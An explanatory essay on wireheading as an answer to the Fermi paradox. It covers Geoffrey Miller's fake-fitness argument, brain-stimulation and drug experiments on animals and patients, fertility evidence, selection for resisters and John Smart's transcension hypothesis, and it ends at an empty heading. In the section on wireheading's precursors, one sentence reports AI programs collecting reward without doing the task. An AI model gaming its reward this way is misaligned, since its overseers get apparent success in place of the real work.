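# The wireheading answer to the Fermi paradox: civilizations lost in bliss

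## Fermi's question and Geoffrey Miller's answer

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the many chances alien civilizations have had to arise and spread through the galaxy and the absence of any sign of them. One proposed answer is that a species capable of interstellar travel will first learn to produce pleasure directly, or to live in simulated worlds, and will then stop caring about anything outside. It may die out or carry on quietly at home, and either way nobody on Earth hears from it. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) gave the best-known version of this idea in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*. It remains a speculation, since nobody has observed an alien civilization and all the evidence comes from animals and people on Earth.

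The paradox takes its name from a lunch at Los Alamos, New Mexico, probably in the summer of 1950. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked three colleagues, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, where everybody was. They laughed, because they understood that he meant extraterrestrials. In 1984, Eric Jones collected letters from the three colleagues in *Where Is Everybody?*, and their memories differ on what followed. York remembered estimates of how likely Earth-like planets are, how likely life is on such a planet, and how long high technology lasts, from which Fermi concluded that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over. Teller thought little came of the conversation, except perhaps a remark that Earth lies in the sticks, far from the galaxy's centre. York also recalled, though so hazily that he advised Jones to discount it, Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight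 might be impossible, that nobody might ever judge it worth the effort, or that technological civilizations might not last long enough. The pleasure explanation combines the last two of these possibilities.

Fermi published nothing on the subject. The astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, turned the question into an argument. He started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now, and asked how long humans would need to reach any given planet in the galaxy if they were the first species to try. Suppose they send ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and each colony later sends out ships of its own. If nobody pauses between trips, the frontier advances at a tenth of the speed of light. In 650,000 years it covers 65,000 light-years,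 far enough to take in most of the galaxy. If the colonists rest between voyages for about as long as a voyage lasts, the time roughly doubles.

The galaxy is about ten billion years old, so even the slower crossing takes little more than a hundredth of one per cent of its age. Hart allowed two million years to be generous. He reasoned that if aliens exist but have not had time to reach us, the galaxy must have gone some 5,000 such periods without a spacefaring species and then produced two within a single period. He thought that was too great a coincidence. He also did not think the ships were impossible. By his figures, a fusion-powered ship would set out carrying about nine times its own weight in fuel, and the crew's descendants would finish the trip.

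If interstellar travel is feasible and there has been enough time for it, we have to explain either why no other civilizations exist or why they never came here. Hart concluded that humans are probably alone in the galaxy. He called explanations based on a lack of interest or motivation "sociological". One of his examples, the Contemplation Hypothesis, is that advanced civilizations care mainly about spiritual contemplation and have no interest in space, which is similar to the pleasure explanation. Hart rejected all sociological explanations because each would have to hold for every civilization at every stage of its history.

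### Wireheading and its precursors

Wireheading means producing reward or pleasure directly, by electrode, drug or simulation, without the outcome that the reward evolved or was designed to track. Food is pleasant because ancestors who enjoyed eating were more likely to live and breed, but a current through the right part of the brain gives the pleasure without the meal. The historian Thomas Moynihan and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure*, credit the word "wirehead" to Larry Niven's science fiction story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969). Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, trace "wireheading" to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. The two accounts are compatible, because Niven's stories refer to those experiments.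 AI researchers now also use the word for programs that collect their reward without doing the task, such as a game-playing program that kept circling to pick up bonus items and never finished the race.

Novelists had the idea long before Miller. An alien society in Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937) develops pocket radio sets and "radio-brain-stimulation", according to SciFi Mind's *Olaf Stapledon’s Star Maker*. Many of its people use the sets for sexual broadcasts, and the passion for "radio-bliss" becomes a drug. In *The Final Circle of Paradise*, by the Soviet novelists Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, anyone could build such a device from an ordinary radio. Turchin and Denkenberger compare its effect to a controlled lucid dream, so pleasant that users do not want to come back, and they die of exhaustion. Some may kill a person who interrupts them. In Herbert Franke's *The Orchid Cage*, machines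 built to maximize human happiness remove every organ that might cause pain, until only disembodied pleasure centres are left.

The use of this idea to explain the silent skies also predates Miller's essay. By 1964 the Polish writer Stanisław Lem had linked the rats to cinema, pornography and Disneyland, and had suggested that civilizations might seal themselves inside virtual pleasures, which would explain why telescopes find nothing. At a 1971 conference on the search for extraterrestrials, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed that civilizations collapse inward into meditation and intoxication, with the hippies as an early case. Stent pointed to beat attitudes and drugs, and Miller to the Xbox. The article in The Conversation warns that an idea that keeps returning, each time with the current decade's vices as proof, may be a preconception.

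### Miller's argument

Miller begins with two possibilities. Scientists may overestimate how often intelligence evolves, or intelligent species may have some deep tendency to limit or destroy themselves. After Hiroshima, some people thought this tendency was toward nuclear war. Miller suggests it is toward entertainment, writing that aliens do not blow themselves up but "just get addicted to computer games."

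Miller bases his answer on how natural selection builds minds. Animals don't directly perceive their fitness, which in biology means success at leaving descendants. They perceive fitness cues, such as a sweet taste, that went with survival and reproduction in the past. In a longer version of the essay for the magazine *Seed*, which Outside the Beltway's *Hey, Is Anyone Out There?* quotes at length, Miller explains why brains rely on cues. No brain could compute which action would leave the most great-grandchildren in every possible circumstance, and evolution could not adapt brains in advance to the surroundings in which people now live. Brains therefore use short-cuts that worked on average under ancestral conditions. People pursue tasty food and attractive mates, and for most of history survival and children tended to follow.

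Miller thinks technology is better at supplying the cues our minds follow than the things those cues once indicated, and he calls the result fake fitness. Soda costs less than fresh juice, watching *Friends* takes less effort than having friends, and filming *Star Wars* is far easier than colonizing a galaxy. Since the mind follows only the cue, people have little reason to pursue the real thing when a substitute is easier to get. The *Star Wars* example matters most for the Fermi paradox because it assumes that a film can satisfy the urge to explore. That assumption is open to doubt. When Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2007) discussed the essay, one commenter replied that science fiction expresses a longing for other worlds and does not replace it. The commenter offered to give up *Serenity*, another of Miller's examples, for a walk on another world.

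A species might still save itself if its resistance grew as fast as its temptations, but Miller says the technology of fake fitness improves much faster than people learn to resist it. This is plausible for inherited resistance, which spreads only over generations, as susceptible people have fewer children, while a new games console takes a few years to develop. But Miller supports the claim only with illustrations. He says that when the printing press arrived, people read more novels and had fewer children, and that when the Xbox 360 arrived, people preferred playing a virtual ape to being a real human. He gives no birth figures for either case. He also leaves out bans and customs, which can take effect faster than genetic change. Turchin and Denkenberger think societies have generally coped with dangerous addictions because these spread slowly enough to allow countermeasures or affect only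 a small part of the population. They leave open whether people would have time to adapt to much stronger pleasures.

Miller next argues that effort is already moving from physical goods to virtual ones. Around 1900, he writes, inventors worked mostly on the physical world, and his examples run from cars, zeppelins and electric lights to zippers and bras. For 2005 he lists the companies that usually receive the most patents (IBM, Matsushita, Canon, Hewlett-Packard, Micron Technology, Samsung, Intel, Hitachi, Toshiba and Sony) and remarks that Boeing, Toyota and Wonderbra are missing. From this he infers that most inventions now concern virtual entertainment. The inference is weak because he compares a list of products with a list of companies, and the companies are hard to classify. Intel and Micron make chips for factories and laboratories as well as for games, and Hitachi builds trains.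 Patent counts also depend on how readily an industry files for them. The lists show that electronics firms patent a great deal, but they fall well short of showing that a civilization has turned away from the physical world.

Miller extends his argument from humans to every other intelligent species. He suspects that a period of "fitness-faking narcissism" is inevitable once intelligent life evolves, and he calls it the Great Temptation. A technological species can shape its own experience to supply the cues of survival and reproductive success without the substance. He thinks most such species probably go extinct gradually, without needing a catastrophe, as they give more time and resources to their pleasures and less to their children. This generalization depends on the opening point about cues. If every mind that natural selection produces has to follow cues, then every such mind has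 the same weakness, whatever its body or planet.

Miller allows for some survivors. Personality varies and is partly heritable, so some lineages may resist temptation, and their descendants will evolve more self-control, conscientiousness and pragmatism, along with a horror of virtual entertainment, psychoactive drugs and contraception. Miller believes this is already happening on Earth among Christian and Muslim fundamentalists and anti-consumerism activists, a claim that can be tested against birth rates. He writes that these "practical-minded breeders" will inherit the earth, as similar aliens may have inherited a few other planets, and that first contact will be a meeting of "dead-serious super-parents".

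This ending is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Miller relies on the Great Temptation to explain why nobody has come, but his survivors are disciplined, practical and fond of large families, which are roughly the traits of successful colonists. On Hart's timescale, their descendants could fill the galaxy in about a million years. Miller doesn't explain why they haven't, except to suggest that they are few.

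### Three versions of the essay

Miller's often-quoted text exists in three versions. The earliest appeared in January 2006 on the website Edge, as a response to its annual question for scientists and writers, which that year was "What is your dangerous idea?" The *Seed* version, "Why We Haven't Met Any Aliens", also dates from 2006. It adds a passage on why brains need short-cuts and compares aliens who have turned inward to "a self-stimulating rat" pressing a bar that sends current into its brain and releases dopamine. Really Rocket Science's *Fermi's Paradox* quotes the rat comparison from *Seed*, together with a joke about extinction as "Game Over" in the Game of Life. Miller (2007), *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, a chapter in John Brockman's collection of the Edge answers, returns to the Edge wording and omits the rat comparison.

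The rat example changes the argument, because the Edge text never mentions electrodes. Apart from two drugs, Ecstasy and a kind of cannabis, the temptations it describes reach people through the senses and resemble things an ancestor would have had good reason to want. An electrode needs no such resemblance because it stimulates the brain's reward system directly. Both count as wireheading in the broad sense, but a person can tire of a game or notice that soda is not juice, and whether anyone tires of electrical stimulation is a separate question. Evidence about electrodes therefore does not automatically apply to televisions and game consoles, or the other way round.

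### Extinction or contentment

Every version of the essay also conflates two fates. Early on, the aliens are alive but "forget to send radio signals or colonize space" because they are too busy with their amusements. Later, most of them die out. Centauri Dreams discussed the first fate, asking why anyone would bother to contact real beings, who are distant and perhaps incomprehensible, when a virtual world is so much more responsive. It also raised the possibility that we might one day find such a civilization inside some enormous engineering project.

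Extinction could be quick by astronomical standards. A species of eight billion in which each generation is seven-tenths the size of the one before would fall below a single individual after about 64 generations, or a little over 1,900 years if a generation lasts 30 years. That is a tiny fraction of the time Hart allows for crossing the galaxy. But the birth rate would have to stay low in every group until the end, and any group that kept having children would make up a growing share of the population. Turchin and Denkenberger think wireheading alone is very unlikely to drive humanity extinct, partly because it is hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at the same time.

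Contented survival requires less of pleasure than extinction does, because pleasure only has to keep the inhabitants at home. They may go on having children, or may hardly need to. Hart allowed that medicine might one day extend human life to several thousand years, and a population that seldom dies can replace itself with few births. But pleasure would have to keep them at home for millions or even billions of years, and throughout that time they would need energy and working machinery, which an outside observer might detect. Extinction doesn't require pleasure to last that long, but it does require artificial pleasure to override hunger, self-preservation and the wish for children in a whole population. The best-known evidence that it could do so in even one animal comes from the rats in Miller's simile.

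## Whether pleasure can stop a whole species

### Rats that forgot to eat

James Olds and Peter Milner, who worked at McGill University in Montreal, let rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. They did not measure starvation, and the rats died because the experimenters killed them to examine their brains. The experiment is usually retold as a rat pressing the lever for pleasure until it starves, and a teaching text from ENS Lyon, a French university, gives this as Olds and Milner's finding. Turchin and Denkenberger say in their introduction that the rats died of exhaustion, but correct this later in the same paper.

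The sessions in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) were too short for a rat to starve. Each rat spent time on two consecutive days in a box with a large lever. For three hours, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each press sent a current into the rat's brain, and for another half-hour the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, pressed in 75 to 92 per cent of the intervals while the current was on. Olds and Milner thought this control over behaviour was "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" in earlier animal experiments. At some other sites the rats avoided the lever, and at many the current made no difference.

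Later tests came closer to the legend. *James Olds*, a memoir by Thompson (1999), quotes Olds's account of a rat that had gone 24 hours without food. Olds put it on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of each arm, and stimulated its brain when it was halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there, never reaching the food. But when Olds switched off the current to a rat in a lever box, it did not behave like a person deprived of heroin. It pressed the lever about seven times and went to sleep.

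In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958), Olds measured how strong the drive for brain stimulation was and how long it lasted. He made rats cross a grid that shocked their feet to get from one lever to another, and raised the shock until they gave up. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation endured far stronger shocks than hungry rats running for food. Given continuous access, a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. The appetite for stimulation wore off in rats with electrodes in the septal area, which had produced the most striking results in 1954. One that pressed about 1,000 times when it had only an hour a day pressed no more than 1,000 times in a full 24 hours.

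Rats did starve themselves in work by Aryeh Routtenberg, a student of Olds. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day to press a lever for food, then added a second lever that stimulated the brain. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent the hour on stimulation and lost weight, while rats with septal electrodes kept pressing for food. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, the experimenters measured only the weight loss because they needed the rats alive at the end for anatomical work. Stimulation can therefore override hunger, at least at some sites in the brain and when the animal has only that same hour to eat. A civilization would presumably not restrict its meals in this way. Extinction also depends more on breeding than on eating, and none of these experiments made a rat choose between stimulation and its young.

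### Monkeys and a patient

Drugs offer a harsher test, because experimenters have given animals free access to them for weeks. Johanson and colleagues (1976), whom Turchin and Denkenberger quote at length, let rhesus monkeys inject themselves with stimulants for 23 hours a day. Most of the monkeys given cocaine or one of three amphetamines died within five days, and only one survived longer than 15. But three of the five monkeys given diethylpropion, another stimulant, were still alive when the experiment ended after about four weeks, two of them despite heavy use. One monkey ate less at first but was eating normally again by day 13, while still taking the drug. Another never ate more than a fifth of what it had eaten before and probably starved.

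Some of the monkeys died of overdoses, but Turchin and Denkenberger expect pure wireheading to carry less risk of overdose than opiates do, since it would not affect the brain's control of breathing. They also reason that the body builds up tolerance to a drug but not to direct stimulation of neurons. An electrode could therefore keep an animal hooked for longer than cocaine does and kill it less often. That would fit better with the version of Miller's story in which the aliens live on contentedly than with the one in which they die out.

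The best-documented human case is a woman whose doctors implanted electrodes to relieve severe chronic pain. Portenoy and colleagues reported in 1986 that one electrode, in the thalamus, also produced erotic sensations, though never orgasm. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. In the last two years covered by the report, she had attacks of anxiety, drank water compulsively and was almost completely inactive. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) mentions a similar report from 2005 about a man with an implanted electrode.

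Her case is the closest human parallel to Miller's rat, and it did remove one person from ordinary life. But it is a single case, in a patient already in severe pain, and the electrode was not aimed at the brain's main reward pathway. She also resisted at times, begging her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but soon demanded it back. An addict can ask for this kind of help in a society where some people are not stimulating themselves, though it may not work.

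### Wanting without liking

The woman's anxiety raises the question of whether compulsive pressing is pleasant at all. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, distinguish liking, the pleasure of having a reward, from wanting, the pull toward it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they describe how experiments on taste led them to this distinction.

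Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do, so experimenters can judge whether a rat likes a taste without making it work for anything. When researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the brain chemical dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food or any other reward, but they still licked their lips normally when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, with no sign that they liked it better. Both results count against the view, held by many scientists in the 1980s, that dopamine produces pleasure.

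Robinson and Berridge explain addiction on this basis. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive, so that a syringe or a familiar street corner triggers increasingly strong wanting even if the drug gives less pleasure. The change can last for months or years after the person stops. They also cite an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both were worthless and that they were choosing them equally often, but they pressed more often for the cocaine.

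Accounts conflict on whether one famous patient enjoyed having his brain stimulated. The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a 24-year-old man, known as B-19, a button connected to electrodes in his brain, and the man pressed it some 1,500 times in three hours. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, Heath reported that the man felt pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested vigorously when the session ended. According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, he expressed no delight in the sensations. His protest does not settle whether he enjoyed them, since a person may object fiercely to losing something he wants but does not enjoy.

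Some researchers argue that the theory fits cocaine and amphetamines but not opioids, which may not depend on dopamine in the same way. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it fits opioids too, but acknowledge that this is controversial. Opioids matter here because they can increase liking itself. They double a rat's lip-licking response to sugar when injected into a small part of its nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain. Real pleasure can therefore be manipulated too, and a species with better neuroscience than ours could presumably produce a great deal of it.

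Miller's argument depends more on wanting than on liking. A species trapped by an irresistible urge could be just as silent even if it were miserable. But a trap without enjoyment is easier to avoid, because people outside it can see what it does to those inside. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly argue that if wireheading killed its users quickly, others would learn to avoid it, so the dangerous kind would seem harmless or even helpful at first and do its damage after it had spread. Strong liking without compulsion might not stop anybody from working. Turchin and Denkenberger cite J. Taylor's argument that safe stimulation could increase motivation, supported by experiments in which depressed people stimulated themselves only when they felt depressed.

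### Entertainment and birth rates

Brain electrodes are rare, so for now any effect on a whole population has to come from the milder temptations Miller lists. The best evidence concerns Brazil, where the birth rate fell from almost six children per woman in 1970 to about three in 1991. The television network Rede Globo reached different parts of the country in different years, so *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) could compare births in places that had just received the signal with births in places that had not yet received it. This is much better than comparing families with and without a television, because those families differ in many other ways.

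When Globo's signal arrived, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 5 per cent, roughly the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. The effect was strongest among poorer women. So entertainment can lower birth rates, as Miller supposed when he wrote about novels. But viewers in Brazil seem to have copied a way of life they saw on the screen, which is different from fake fitness, where a substitute for children satisfies people so much that they no longer want real ones. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under in Globo's soap operas, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one. Parents within reach of the signal also tended to name their children after the characters. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea conclude that the soap operas, and not television in general, changed people's choices.

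The internet has had mixed effects on fertility. Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella (2019), in *Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?*, found that fast connections in Germany raised births among highly educated women aged 25 and over. Although the internet supplies games and pornography, it also made it more common for women to work from home or part-time, which made it easier to combine a job with raising a baby. The study found no clear effect on births in other groups.

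In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine (2025) concluded that short-term changes in incomes and prices cannot explain the wider decline in fertility. They think parenthood has become less important to adults relative to other things they want from life. This is compatible with Miller's argument, since more attractive ways to spend an evening could be part of the reason, but Kearney and Levine also point to changing norms and to new opportunities and constraints at work. Fertility can fall very low without wireheading. South Korea had about 0.75 births per woman in 2024, and at that rate each generation is little more than a third the size of the one before.

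### Who would refuse

Most people asked directly say they would refuse artificial happiness. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, unaware that none of it was real. Dan Weijers put a version of this choice to students in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), and 84 per cent declined to plug in. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 77 per cent said they would refuse and 13 per cent said they would accept.

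People answer differently when they imagine they are already in the machine. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation, and whether they would leave. When told nothing about their life outside, 46 per cent chose to stay, compared with 87 per cent when told they would wake up as a prisoner and half when told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. People's usual refusal to enter the machine therefore seems to come partly from attachment to the life they already have.

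That weakens the surveys as evidence against Miller. His aliens buy one more entertaining product each year, rather than choosing once between reality and a tank, and their children grow up with all of it. For those children, leaving would be the big change, and De Brigard's results suggest that many of them would stay. Still, a minority who refuse may be enough to keep the species going.

### Selection for resisters

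Miller and Turchin and Denkenberger agree that natural selection would work against the trap, and the process is faster than one might expect. Suppose that of 1 billion people, 99 per cent are susceptible and have about one child per couple, so that their numbers halve each generation. The other 1 per cent are resisters with about three children per couple, and their numbers grow by half. If children take after their parents, the population develops as follows, in millions:

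| Generation | Susceptible | Resisters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 248 | 23 | 270 |
| 4 | 62 | 51 | 113 |
| 5 | 31 | 76 | 107 |
| 8 | 4 | 256 | 260 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 1,297 | 1,298 |

By the fifth generation, the resisters are a majority and the total population is near its lowest point. By the twelfth, the resisters alone number more than a billion. At 30 years per generation, this takes about 360 years, a tiny fraction of the time needed to cross a galaxy.

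Something like this growth has happened on Earth. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who keep television and most other electronic entertainment out of their homes, numbered about 5,000 in 1900 and about 400,000 by the mid-2020s. Few outsiders join, so nearly all of the increase comes from large families whose children mostly stay. This supports Miller's remark about religious groups with many children. But the Amish resist temptation partly by declining modern technology, so a planet of people like them would be in no danger of extinction from video games but might never build a starship.

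The calculation assumes that resisters' children are resisters too. If a share *d* of each generation defects to the susceptible way of life, the number of resisters is multiplied by 1.5 × (1 − *d*) per generation. At 20 per cent defection, it still grows by a fifth per generation and passes a billion after 26 generations, or about 780 years. If more than a third defect, the number shrinks. At 40 per cent, it falls by a tenth every generation, and both groups head for extinction.

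Such a high rate would be hard to sustain, since selection also acts on defection. Children who leave have few descendants, so the genes or upbringing that kept others from leaving become more common. People vary in their susceptibility to drugs. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, and that genes influence how strongly drugs sensitize the brain. Turchin and Denkenberger add that some minds might come to rely less on reward and more on rules about what one ought to do.

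To keep a whole species trapped, temptations would have to keep improving faster than resistance, as Miller says they do. A family that has learned to ignore games may have no defence against a cheap and safe brain implant. The rat experiments are discouraging because the electrode's position mattered a great deal, so resisting electrodes might require never getting one. That is easy at present, since deep brain stimulation costs $30,000 to $50,000 and carries a 3 per cent chance of bleeding in the brain, according to Turchin and Denkenberger. They expect cheaper and less invasive methods to remove that protection. However, somebody has to invent the next temptation, and the people most absorbed in artificial pleasure are also the ones whose numbers are falling. In the example, only 31 million of them are left by the fifth generation. Unless machines take over the work, temptations should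 improve more slowly as their customers disappear.

A civilization might also collapse before selection has made resistance common. In the second generation of the example, the population has fallen by almost three-quarters, and more than nine in ten of the survivors are still susceptible. If the susceptible stop maintaining power stations and farms, the resisters will go hungry too. But a collapse would probably also destroy the implants and game consoles, so the survivors' pleasure would again depend on food and children. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest one exception, which is that plants genetically modified to produce drugs could keep growing in the ruins.

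## The transcension hypothesis and other reasons to turn inward

Miller's aliens stay at home because they are fooled by their pleasures, but a civilization might also stay because it has found something better to do there. In *The transcension hypothesis*, the futurist John Smart (2012) argued that all sufficiently advanced civilizations move into ever smaller and denser computers, end up in something like a black hole, and so leave the visible universe. Smart considers this inward turn a normal part of a civilization's development, while Miller considers it a failure.

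Under wireheading, natural selection can favor resisters, who can outbreed addicts. Smart's civilizations, however, become more capable as they turn inward, and he regards those that stay outside as "developmental failures". Milan Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, traces the general idea to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and describes Smart's version as a variation.

### Cosmic history as an embryo

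Smart borrows his framework from evolutionary developmental biology. Identical twins start with the same genes and pass through the same stages, although their fingerprints differ. Smart thinks the universe also combines many unpredictable processes, which he calls evolutionary, with a few predictable ones, which he calls developmental. He puts the inward turn among the predictable ones, so every civilization would eventually turn inward, whatever its history.

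An embryo develops reliably because it descends from countless embryos that developed successfully, while those that went wrong left no descendants. For the universe to develop in this way, it would need ancestors too. In a later essay, *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), Smart makes his reasoning depend on the universe reproducing within some larger multiverse. The physicist Lee Smolin has conjectured that black holes give birth to new universes, which would let universes reproduce, but nobody has observed a universe other than our own. Without reproduction, the analogy gives little reason to expect civilizations to share a common destination. Smart points out that two stars of the same type age alike, but gravity and nuclear physics are enough to explain that.

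One reader of the essay objected that older organisms fail less often than embryos partly because the defective ones have already died. Smart replied that mature organisms also have more ways of correcting errors. He thought this mattered more, but called that view an intuition.

### STEM compression

Smart's evidence for a common destination is a trend he calls STEM compression, in which the most complex systems use less and less space, time, energy and matter for each computation. He sees the most complex things in cosmic history appearing in ever smaller places, from galaxies to stars, planets, cities and finally computers. He also uses the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's comparison of how much energy flows through a given mass. A kilogram of human brain uses about 15 watts, while a kilogram of the Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts.

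The cosmologist John Barrow had already proposed ranking civilizations by the smallest things they can control. His scale, as Centauri Dreams describes it, runs from objects their own size through genes, molecules, atoms, nuclei and elementary particles to spacetime. The Planck length, where present physics stops working, is some 35 powers of ten smaller than a metre, while the observable universe is only about 27 powers of ten larger.

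The trend toward smaller, denser systems comes from picking one complex thing in each era and ignoring how far it then spread. Bacteria are tiny and live almost everywhere on Earth. Computers have shrunk enormously, and people have responded by building more of them in more places, with plans now extending to orbit. Ivliev (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that SpaceX unveiled an orbital data-centre satellite in June 2026, ahead of a filing for up to a million of them. A million satellites at about 120 kilowatts each would use 120 gigawatts.

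### How small a computer can get

Smart expects miniaturization to reach its physical limit within about 250 to 600 years. The lower figure comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd, whose paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) calculated the limits on what a one-kilogram computer could do. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinct state to another, and that time gets shorter as the system's energy increases. A system with energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the computer could use its entire mass as energy, it would reach about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, some 40 powers of ten beyond an ordinary computer of 2000. Closing that gap would take about 133 doublings, or roughly 266 years at one doubling every two years, which is close to Lloyd's figure of 250.

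Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that the exponential progress known as Moore's law, which he called "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature," would continue for so long.

The figure of 600 years comes from Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004). They calculated the most computing any civilization could ever do in a universe whose accelerating expansion carries matter out of reach. They imagined a shell of self-replicating machines spreading outward at nearly the speed of light, converting matter into radiation and beaming it home. The limit came to about 10¹²⁰ bits, which computing that kept growing at the rate of Moore's law would reach within 600 years. Smart's later date for the inward turn is therefore based on a calculation about a civilization that harvests every galaxy it can reach.

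Smart proposes that advanced civilizations end up in black holes, regions so dense that not even light can escape from inside their boundary, the horizon. Compressing a computer shortens the distance signals have to travel, and a black hole is as compressed as matter can get. But by Lloyd's figures, a one-kilogram black hole would perform no more operations per second than a one-kilogram computer filling a litre, since both have the same energy, and it would have some 500 trillion times less memory. Its advantage would be faster communication. A signal could travel around it in about the time one bit takes to flip, which suits calculations in which each step depends on the one before.

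Heavier black holes have much more memory, but reading out their results could take far longer. Theory predicts that black holes evaporate by giving off radiation, and Lloyd suggests the radiation might carry the answer. A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Because the lifetime grows with the cube of the mass, one as heavy as the Sun would need more than 10⁶⁰ years. Knowing whether a black hole can compute at all would require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody yet has.

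Minds inside a black hole would not need to send an answer out, but they might not live long. According to general relativity, anything falling into a non-rotating black hole as heavy as the one at the centre of our galaxy would reach the singularity within about a minute by its own clock. Smart's claim that black holes are ideal homes for intelligence is therefore conjecture, even though the limits on speed and memory rest on well-tested physics.

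### Why efficiency does not keep anyone at home

Lloyd's energy limit also weakens the argument that denser computing would keep civilizations at home. A more efficient computer does more with the same energy, but its owners may want more computation than the added efficiency provides. If the energy per operation falls a thousandfold while the number of operations grows a millionfold, total energy use rises a thousandfold. At the physical limit, efficiency cannot improve, so a civilization that wants to compute twice as much needs twice the energy and eventually has to get it from somewhere else.

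The best reply available to Smart is that distance causes delay. Light crosses the Earth in about 0.04 seconds and the Milky Way in nearly 90,000 years, so a mind spread across the galaxy could hardly think as one. This is a good reason to keep any single mind compact, but a civilization could still run compact minds around many stars or, as Ivliev argues, compute at home and also send out probes that need few resources.

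### Waiting for the others

Smart gives black holes a second use, as a fast way for civilizations to meet, because clocks run more slowly in strong gravity. Reiss and Feng (2025) note in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* that laboratories have measured this effect over a few millimetres of height. Satellite navigation would build up errors of about 11 kilometres a day if engineers did not correct for gravity and for the satellites' motion.

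For someone hovering outside a non-rotating black hole, time far away runs faster by a factor of 1/√(1 − *R*/*r*), where *R* is the radius of the horizon and *r* is the person's distance from the centre. When *r* is 1 per cent larger than *R*, the factor is about 10, and it grows without limit as *r* approaches *R*. For a civilization close enough to the horizon, billions of years could pass outside in what felt like a moment. Smart conjectures that it would wait like this until it merged with other civilizations in black holes, and that they would then compare what each had learned.

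A person hovering near a black hole of ten solar masses, at the point where time runs ten times slower, would weigh more than a trillion times as much as on Earth. Reiss and Feng therefore looked for orbits, in which the occupants fall freely and only the difference in gravity across their bodies matters. A human body could survive almost no useful time dilation around black holes left by dead stars. It could survive a factor of about 100 around the black hole at the galaxy's centre, but a billion years outside would still last ten million years on board. Smart's civilizations would have left biology behind, so these limits on human bodies do not rule out his idea.

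Slow clocks do not bring black holes together, however. The mergers that gravitational-wave detectors have recorded were between black holes that were already close. Reiss and Feng cite an estimate of about one stellar black hole per 100,000 cubic light-years near the Sun, which puts typical neighbours some 45 light-years apart. They calculate that moving one of them 200 light-years in two million years would take a peak power of about 10²⁶ watts, roughly a quarter of the Sun's output. A civilization doing that would be expanding its reach and might be quite easy to notice. Cosmic expansion also carries distant galaxies away faster than anything could travel to them, so a merger of all civilizations would need new physics.

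### The case against sending messages

In Smart's account, the prospect of a merger also explains why civilizations would not contact one another beforehand. If a civilization transcends within a few centuries of inventing radio, one that signals a target 1,000 light-years away will be gone long before any reply arrives. That leaves one-way messages and probes, which Smart argues would make the recipients more alike, since they would absorb the sender's science before working out their own. They would then have less to offer one another when they merged. Advanced civilizations might therefore adopt a moral rule against sending anything, which is a form of the zoo hypothesis, the idea that aliens deliberately leave younger civilizations alone.

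This reasoning takes the merger for granted and assumes that a message would narrow a civilization's development more than stimulate it. On Earth, contact between cultures has wiped out traditions and started new ones, so a message from another civilization could do either.

### Smart's tests

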